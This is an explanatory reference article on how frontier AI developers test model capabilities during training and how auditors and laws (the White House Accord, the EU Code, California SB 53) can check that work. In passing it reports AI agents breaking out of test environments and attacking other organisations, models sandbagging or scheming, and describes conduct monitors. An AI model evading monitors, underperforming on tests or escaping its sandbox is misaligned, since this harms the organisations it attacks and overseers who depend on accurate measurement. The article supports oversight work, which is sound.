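# Monitoring AI Capabilities During Training, and How Outside Auditors Can Check It

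## What it means to monitor a model's capabilities during training

Capability monitoring during training means testing an AI model at intervals while its developer is still building it, so that the developer learns early if the model is becoming dangerous. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A capability here is something a model can do when it tries and has good tools, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. The tests focus on a few capabilities that could lead to severe harm, especially helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research.

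### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and code and changes the weights so that the model gradually gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions poorly and can do little with tools.

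Post-training turns that raw model into something people can use. Part of it is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so the model is already in use on the company's machines while it is still being trained.

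Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Engineers use them to restart a run after hardware fails. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so testers can run it, as can anyone else who gets hold of the file. The stage of training affects how much a test can reveal. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, notes that a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) may give testers little information about an early model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

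### Why a test on release day comes late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why testing only before release suits AI poorly. This approach makes sense for medical devices because the harm starts when they are sold. It works for AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a thief can bypass the release process by copying the weights during training, and an employee can misuse a model the public doesn't know about.

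Frontier developers also deploy their best models internally, for use within the company, for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper's example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore recommends, at a minimum, testing models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

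The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and was by then working to become an evaluator inside the companies, so it had an interest in making this point. METR had made the general case twenty months before.

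Astra, another OpenAI model, is an example of an early test working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal activities with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* links this pause to the early evidence on Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a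 person guiding each step. All of this is OpenAI's own account, which is good evidence that an early result can lead a developer to act but only weakly supports the claim that the first test came early enough.

Tests just before release also tend to be rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Testing often needs twenty or more business days, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators.

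### One run, from start to finish

In this made-up example, a developer is planning a six-month training run and worries that the model could carry out cyberattacks. Before the run starts, the safety team writes down a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. The threshold here is the ability to break into well-protected networks without human help. The team can't test this ability directly every two weeks, so it picks an indicator, a quantity it can measure. It chooses the number of tasks the model solves in a set of 100 graded hacking tasks. Specialists estimate that a model at the threshold would solve about 70, and the team sets the alarm at 50. The 20-task gap is the early-warning margin, which gives the team time to investigate and tighten security while the model is still improving.

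The plan also lists triggers, the events that make a test due. During pretraining, a test is due each time the training compute (the total computation used in the run) doubles from a set starting point. During reinforcement learning, a test is due every two weeks.

The first trigger occurs in week ten. An engineer briefly fine-tunes the latest checkpoint so that it can follow instructions and use tools, then runs it on the 100 tasks. It solves 9. The model solves 31 at the end of pretraining, 38 after two weeks of reinforcement learning, and 54 after four weeks.

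The alarm goes to one named person, the head of safety, who has two days to decide what to do. She pauses the run, cuts the number of staff who can access the weights from 400 to 30, and orders a slower test in which security experts work alongside the model. The engineer files a record of the checkpoint, the version of the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model had, the score, who saw it and when, and what the head of safety decided and why.

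That is the whole mechanism, and it can break in five places.

1. The indicator can be wrong. The 100 tasks may be short puzzles, while the danger lies in long operations against a defended network. Frontier Model Forum concede that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability.
2. The test can come at the wrong time. The imaginary model gained 16 points in its second fortnight of reinforcement learning. If the team had tested every two months, the first score above the alarm might have been 75, past the threshold itself.
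3. The score can understate the model. Perhaps the checkpoint refused half the tasks, or the engineer gave it clumsy tools. The work of getting a model to show its full capability is elicitation, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) warns that without a dedicated effort at it, tests may miss much of what a model can do. OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpt, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.
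4. People can ignore the result. The 54 may arrive a week before a launch, on the desk of someone whose bonus depends on the launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a deadline.
5. The record can be false or missing. An engineer might run the tasks five times and file the lowest score, or test one checkpoint and write down the name of another, or file nothing.

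The later sections discuss these failures in this order. An outsider with only the finished model and a good set of tests could expose a poor indicator or an understated score. They would need to examine the records and old checkpoints and talk to the people involved to discover that a test in March came six weeks late, that an executive shelved the result, or that the log was fabricated.

### Capability, alignment and conduct

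Three activities are called monitoring, and companies often announce them together. In the hacking example, a capability test measures whether the model can break into a hardened server when a tester instructs it to and equips it well. An alignment test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it breaks in unasked because that is the quickest way to finish some other task. Conduct monitoring means watching agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) during actual work to catch attempted break-ins as they happen.

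OpenAI did all three with Astra. The safety page for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, lists the capability finding, an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, and what OpenAI describe as monitoring of everything the agents did, including their written reasoning. When the conduct monitoring system flags something, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. OpenAI estimate that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

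This surveillance is easily confused with capability monitoring because it also runs during training. OpenAI require it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. But it doesn't measure capability, so a model that could take down a power grid might go a month without a flag because it has had no occasion to attack one. A high score on a hacking test also doesn't indicate bad intent. Capability findings can still affect how widely the surveillance is used, as when OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools after the finding of 7 August.

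An alignment problem can distort measurements of capability. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which the field calls sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is. Saved checkpoints may help with this problem too. Apollo Research argue that when a model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals, earlier checkpoints are worth examining if they can reveal what the final one may hide. They grant that scheming could also develop in a way that no one can detect at any stage.

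### Testing the model and testing the company

In this reference, an evaluator tests the model and an auditor tests the developer's claims and procedures, though one organisation may do both. Others use the terms more loosely. NPR counts reviews of a company's safety protocols as a kind of evaluation, alongside tests for capability and bad behaviour. Brundage and colleagues also define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of models or of the organisations behind them. They reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a stated figure for training compute. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An audit can offer different levels of assurance, meaning confidence for people who cannot see the evidence.

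The distinction matters because accurate scores do not prove a good process. A score is evidence about one model on one date, whereas the claim that a company monitors its models covers every training run, including future ones. Suppose the imaginary developer publishes its four scores, and an evaluator repeats the tests and gets the same numbers. The scores would be just as accurate if no trigger had existed and an engineer had run the tests out of curiosity, if the head of safety had read about the 54 a month later, or if a second team were training a stronger model that nobody tested.

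A score above the alarm threshold may mean that the process is working as designed, but it is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and read the score as bad news about the company.

Brundage and colleagues call the general error abstraction, which means treating partial evidence, such as a test of a single component in isolation, as enough to judge the whole organisation. Several of them work for bodies that assess AI companies and stand to gain from demand for audits. Their argument doesn't depend on trusting them, though, because the example of the second team is enough to support it.

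In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", a programme that several researchers criticised as much narrower than the company had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data. But the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. So having embedded assessors does not yet mean that anyone is auditing whether the capability tests happen on time and lead to decisions.

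### Where the idea came from

The mechanism comes from the safety policies that developers began to adopt in 2023. METR introduced the concept that year, and a developer piloted the first policy in September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published them. METR compared the twelve policies and found nine common elements.

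| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the capabilities that would call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of the weights | Protect the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit access and misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop training on the same ground | 8 |
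| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Say when evaluations must take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the policy over time | 12 |

Every policy addresses accountability and its own revision. The gaps are in the elements that monitoring during training depends on most, and full elicitation is the rarest of the nine. By METR's count, only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi. Even these six differ in their commitments. Microsoft commits to running its first-stage tests during pretraining, again when pretraining ends, and before deployment. OpenAI commits to picking a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe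 risk before release. METR's count covers only the written policies, which are where an auditor would begin.

The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since taken up parts of them. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

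## The pledges and laws that call for it

An auditor needs a written rule to audit against. The made-up developer in the hacking example wrote its own testing plan, so an auditor can compare the records with the plan and find a missed test. If the developer had written only that it monitors its models carefully, the auditor would have nothing to compare the records with.

An accord signed at the White House, a European code of practice backed by a statute, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now add to the companies' own policies. The same six questions apply to each: whom it binds, what they must monitor, at what stage, who checks, who gets the results, and what happens after a breach. The stage matters most, because a duty that begins on release day comes too late to cover training.

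### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and G42, which have their own safety policies, did not sign.

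Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording at length:

1. Internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
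2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

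The first layer refers explicitly to both capabilities and training, and none of the state laws connects the two so plainly. But the Accord doesn't specify which indicator signatories should use or what score should cause concern. One test in a six-month run would arguably count as monitoring during training. The third layer gives the auditor no stated right to see old checkpoints, read the logs or interview staff. The reports go to the board, and no company has promised to show them to the public or to a regulator.

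Business Standard adds that the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

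The phrase "operating as intended" causes a less obvious problem, because the company decides what is intended. If a company follows a plan to test once, at the end of pretraining, with easy puzzles and no tools, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. Auditors normally check both a control's design (whether it would work if people followed it) and its operating effectiveness (whether people followed it throughout the period). Read literally, the Accord's third layer covers only operating effectiveness.

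A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves. The other federal scheme, which Trump ordered in June, is also voluntary. It concerns government scrutiny of models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring, so the check comes at the end of the process.

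### The European code

The most specific rule about testing during training is in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's obligations some other way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

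Signatories to the Code must write a safety framework that describes and justifies a set of trigger points. At each one, they must run what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, throughout the model's life, including its development. Trigger points can be based on elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, or on changes in who has access to the model, how much computation it may use on a task, or which tools and permissions it has. The tests can be automatic and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more widely or more deeply, up to a full assessment of the model's risks. Regardless of the results, it must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

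The made-up developer's plan to test at each doubling of compute and every two weeks would fit this scheme well, but so would a plan with much less testing. The Code sets no numbers for the triggers, so one signatory could choose a doubling of compute and another a tenfold increase. The developer must still write down its choice, give reasons, and send an unredacted copy of the framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of adopting it. This gives an auditor a dated document to hold the company to.

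For the full assessment, the Code requires a developer to bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. It offers 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. By that standard, the four days SecureBio had with Astra were far too few. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early (for instance with a public call open for 20 business days) and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code doesn't require outside evaluators for the lighter tests at the trigger points, so a signatory could comply fully without an outsider seeing any checkpoint until shortly before release.

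Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main weakness for monitoring is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains and uses only internally in California.

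### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company can come under the law before its model is finished. Stricter requirements apply to covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

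Much less of the law covers what the company must do during that run. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and a description of any third parties' involvement. Readers may learn the test results from this report, but only once the model is released.

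The California Legislature's *SB 53* comes closest to covering training in its provisions on internal use. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for large developers to confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Brookings describes these summaries as quarterly. The duty arguably covers a model that is running code during reinforcement learning, though a developer could reply that a model in training isn't yet in use. Three months is also a long time between summaries for a model that improves as fast as the hypothetical one did. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so only the state can compare them with what the developer later publishes.

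The law requires no outside audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required one starting in 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill to meet opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

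Because the law makes these promises enforceable, lawyers have a reason to take the numbers out of them. A developer that promises a test every 14 days can break that promise 26 times a year, while a promise to test "at appropriate intervals" is almost impossible to break.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. This is a poor substitute for reporting capabilities. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the reporting threshold is high, based on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised, and that advocates want it lowered to cover incidents like this year's hackings. Even a lower threshold would not cover a score above the alarm, because a high score isn't an incident. By contrast, a bill introduced in the U.S. House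 in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the outline of California's law but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat offences. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. These audits can cover past training runs as well as releases, but how much they reveal about those runs will depend heavily on what the developer has promised in its framework to do during training.

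| | White House Accord | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Six signatories, by their word | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, on California's model |
| What they must monitor | Capabilities and alignment | Systemic risks, including cyber, biological and chemical, and loss of control | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own thresholds | Much as in California |
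| At what stage | Training and deployment, at no set frequency | Trigger points that the developer chooses, then a full assessment before release | Release, plus regular summaries on internal use | Much as in California |
| Who checks | Internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator | Outside evaluators before release; the Commission | The state; no audit | New York: a state office. Illinois: an independent auditor each year from 2028 |
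| What they report | Findings, to a board committee | Framework and model report, to the AI Office | Framework and transparency report, to the public; internal-use summaries, to the state | New York: incidents within 72 hours, besides published frameworks |
| After a breach | No penalty | Fines up to 3% of turnover; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Up to $1 million per violation | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |

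### What California and Congress are considering

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. The recommendations came out on 18 November. Under the main proposal, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

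This would close the gap in the European code, since outside verifiers would work during the training run. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the Accord, the same findings need only go to the company's board.

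CalMatters lists two other recommendations that would give the state new information. One would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The other would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This disclosure concerns one of the capabilities that developers are supposed to watch, the automation of AI research, and an auditor can compare the stated figure with the records of the company's computing clusters. But a large figure wouldn't show that the automation works, because a company might use a great deal of computing on agents that achieve little. The state would also have to decide which uses count as automation. An agent that designs and runs experiments overnight surely counts, but it is less clear whether an engineer's coding assistant does.

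The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A cap has to be set on something measurable, so if the legislature adopts this one, the state will depend on the kind of measurement that developers now make voluntarily or not at all.

None of this binds anyone yet. Legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a statement to CalMatters, he said he wants "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" in law, but he didn't mention verification during training. California's two new laws on auditors, SB 813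 and AB 1405, regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Congress may act before the states do, or may displace their laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it as a set of national standards on transparency, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessment, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the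 frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The bill's tiers separate two questions that the Accord combines. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the political newsletter amuse on X, describes the tiers based on the bill's text. Large developers would have an annual independent audit of whether they comply with their own framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company uses the model internally, so for these companies, complying with a vague framework would no longer be enough.

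### Whether to require it

Trump is the most prominent defender of letting AI companies police themselves. He sees AI as a race with China that the United States could lose if it imposes rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defends the Accord because he thinks people should have more confidence in the technology now that every major American lab has committed to internal controls and several layers of audit.

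A more careful argument for leaving companies some freedom is that lawmakers don't yet know which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma: if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by trusting the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices, and requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. Tino Cuéllar, one of the report's co-authors, has since gone to work for Anthropic, which benefits from that trust. But the argument is sound, because nobody can yet say which score on which test marks a dangerous model, and a legislature that wrote today's best test into law would probably regret it within a year.

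Licensing could also hurt competition, according to the newsletter amuse on X. If a law requires scarce, licensed verifiers, large companies will book them and new ones will wait. The newsletter compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage has the same effect as a ban. This is a serious objection to a badly designed licensing scheme, though the FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers only for companies that could withstand the wait. The newsletter also acknowledges that the bill's sponsors saw the problem, since the bill orders a yearly study of the market for assessors.

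On the other side, Newsom calls self-regulation the fox guarding the henhouse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assemblymember behind AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot "grade its own homework". Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants slower AI development, doubts that companies will take strong enough measures unless governments intervene. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks that even mandatory private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

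Within the industry, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A Carnegie Endowment survey found that about three in four Californians want the government to require testing of advanced models, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Signing such a statement takes a government little effort, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than a statute would be.

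The case for mandates is stronger than the case against them, but it supports a narrower mandate than some advocates want. Uncertainty about which test is best is a good reason to let developers choose their indicators and revise them often, but not to let them decide whether to keep a record, stick to their own schedule, or let outsiders check. METR's comparison also showed that voluntary policies have been patchy on when to test. California's experience also supports a mandate, since supporters of SB 53 gave up the audit, among other things, to meet opposition.

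A mandate can also fail if it only requires a company to keep its commitments, because the company can word them so that they demand little. The remedy is either to have someone judge whether the commitments are adequate, as in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, or to set a public standard that specifies the form of the commitments but lets the developer choose the tests.

### A duty that an auditor could test

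The first layer of the Accord shows how much work such a standard would have to do. "Monitor the capabilities" of models in training is a duty that almost any company could claim to meet. For the made-up developer and its hacking tasks, it might become:

> In every training run that the company expects to pass 10^26 operations, the evaluation team tests a new checkpoint within three working days of each doubling of compute beyond 10^25 operations, and at least every 14 days during reinforcement learning. Each test uses the current 100 hacking tasks, with the tools and number of attempts fixed in the test plan. The team sends the score within one day to the head of safety, who records a written decision within two days of any score of 50 or more.

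The sentence is awkward, but an auditor can use it. The company's computing records show which runs took place and when compute doubled, so the auditor can work out every date on which a test was due. Each date should have a checkpoint, a score and a message to the head of safety, and each score of 50 or more should also have a decision. If any of these is missing, the company has broken its pledge, however dangerous anyone thinks the model is. The numbers here are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own. A developer could also meet every requirement in the sentence using 100 tasks that have little to do with breaking into a real network.

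## Choosing what to measure

Hacking tasks are worth running only if success at them is related to the harm the developer fears. To connect the two, the developer can list the steps a person or model would have to complete to cause that harm, pick the step that is hardest today, and find a task that represents it. The developer then decides what score on the task would mean that a model has reached the capability threshold. Any of these judgements could be wrong, so an auditor needs to see them in writing, with reasons.

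### From a harm to a score

No developer can test for every conceivable harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets five conditions for tracking a capability closely. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with older tools. And it must be either immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement on this basis. A second list, for further research, includes help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Requiring measurability makes sense for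 a testing programme, but it means that a danger nobody can measure yet gets less routine testing than a familiar one.

Suppose the first harm is a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with a large cyber business, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, gets in, secures a lasting foothold, obtains credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines, and finally takes control of the network.

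The hardest stage deserves most of the testing because it has the most effect on how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose a model completes six of the stages 90% of the time and the seventh 10% of the time. If the attack requires all seven, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others, it works about 5% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power, times 0.1). Making the model perfect at the six easy stages would raise this to only 10%, while improving the hard stage to 50% would raise it to 27%.

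The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of the hardest step a bottleneck assessment. For a well-defended network, specialists might decide that the bottleneck is finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The developer can't easily keep a supply of unknown flaws for testing, so it uses a substitute. OpenAI built a test from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, choosing the most recently disclosed ones so that the model's training data was less likely to cover them, according to Cybersecurity360's *Zero-day, exploit e sandbox*. The score could be the number of the 20 flaws that the model turns into a working attack. Specialists would then estimate the threshold score, as they did for the 100 hacking tasks.

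This substitute gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one, which may be the harder part. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Cybersecurity360 reports that Astra discovered new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer) and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

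The biological case differs because a person usually has to do the physical work. Broadly, someone would have to plan an attack, obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it. Experts might judge that a novice would most likely fail at the laboratory work, since people normally learn it by practising alongside someone experienced. For the substitute task, the model could answer questions about why a harmless experiment went wrong, with its answers scored against those of working biologists. If the experts think a novice would need advice as good as a trained scientist's, the developer could set the threshold at the median scientist's score.

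There are more weak points here than in the cyber case. A correct written answer may not help someone who can't recognise the problem at the bench. The experts may also have picked the wrong bottleneck, since a group with one skilled technician doesn't lack laboratory skill. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative, the threat simulation, in which novices attempt a long stretch of the whole process, some with a model and some without. This doesn't depend on guessing the bottleneck correctly, but it is far slower. A simpler option is for a developer to show that its new model scores below an older one that it already considers safe. This works well for small models but is useless for the most capable model anyone has trained.

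### Four kinds of indicator

| Indicator | Cost | Speed | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss or perplexity | Almost nothing, since developers compute it anyway | Continuous | Very distant: it measures prediction, not any dangerous act |
| Automated benchmark | Low once the questions exist | Hours | Moderate: it usually covers one piece of knowledge or skill |
| Long agent task | High: engineers must build a realistic environment | Hours to days per attempt | Close for cyberattack and AI research, less so for biology |
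| Trial with human participants | Highest: staff, participants, often a laboratory | Months | Closest for biology, though still a simulation |

The indicators that are quickest and easiest to run measure the harm least directly, so a developer needs several. The developer in our made-up example already has a benchmark and a slower test with security experts, and it could also watch its training loss every day. The more demanding tests can help correct the easier ones. If a model does well on the benchmark but badly in a realistic simulation, the developer learns that its benchmark exaggerates the danger and can adjust the threshold score.

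Benchmarks are the main tool for measuring capabilities. Many cyber benchmarks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it three months later. A 49-point rise in three months shows that the indicator is sensitive, but it is harder to establish construct validity, meaning that a test measures what its makers claim. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and whether a biology test captures dangerous skill or just general knowledge of microbes.

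A model's score can also depend on how the questions are worded. For example, a model may answer a biology question correctly in one phrasing and fail it in another. A developer can check for this by asking each question in several ways and reporting how much the scores vary.

Long agent tasks come closer to the real activity. An agent might spend many hours in a simulated company network, where it has to choose its own targets and recover from mistakes. METR condenses results on tasks of different lengths into a single "time horizon". Long tasks are less convenient to score, because two attempts by the same model can end very differently. Each attempt may also take a lot of computing, so developers often have only a handful of results.

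### Perplexity as a monitor

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, charts how well the company's base models (models straight from pretraining) predict text. AI companies normally keep this measurement secret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models on this measure and agree on limits based partly on it.

To calculate perplexity, the developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model gave to each token (word or piece of a word) that came next. Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The developer takes the natural logarithm of each, reverses the sign and averages the results: (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which pretraining reduces. Raising *e* to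 that power gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely options.

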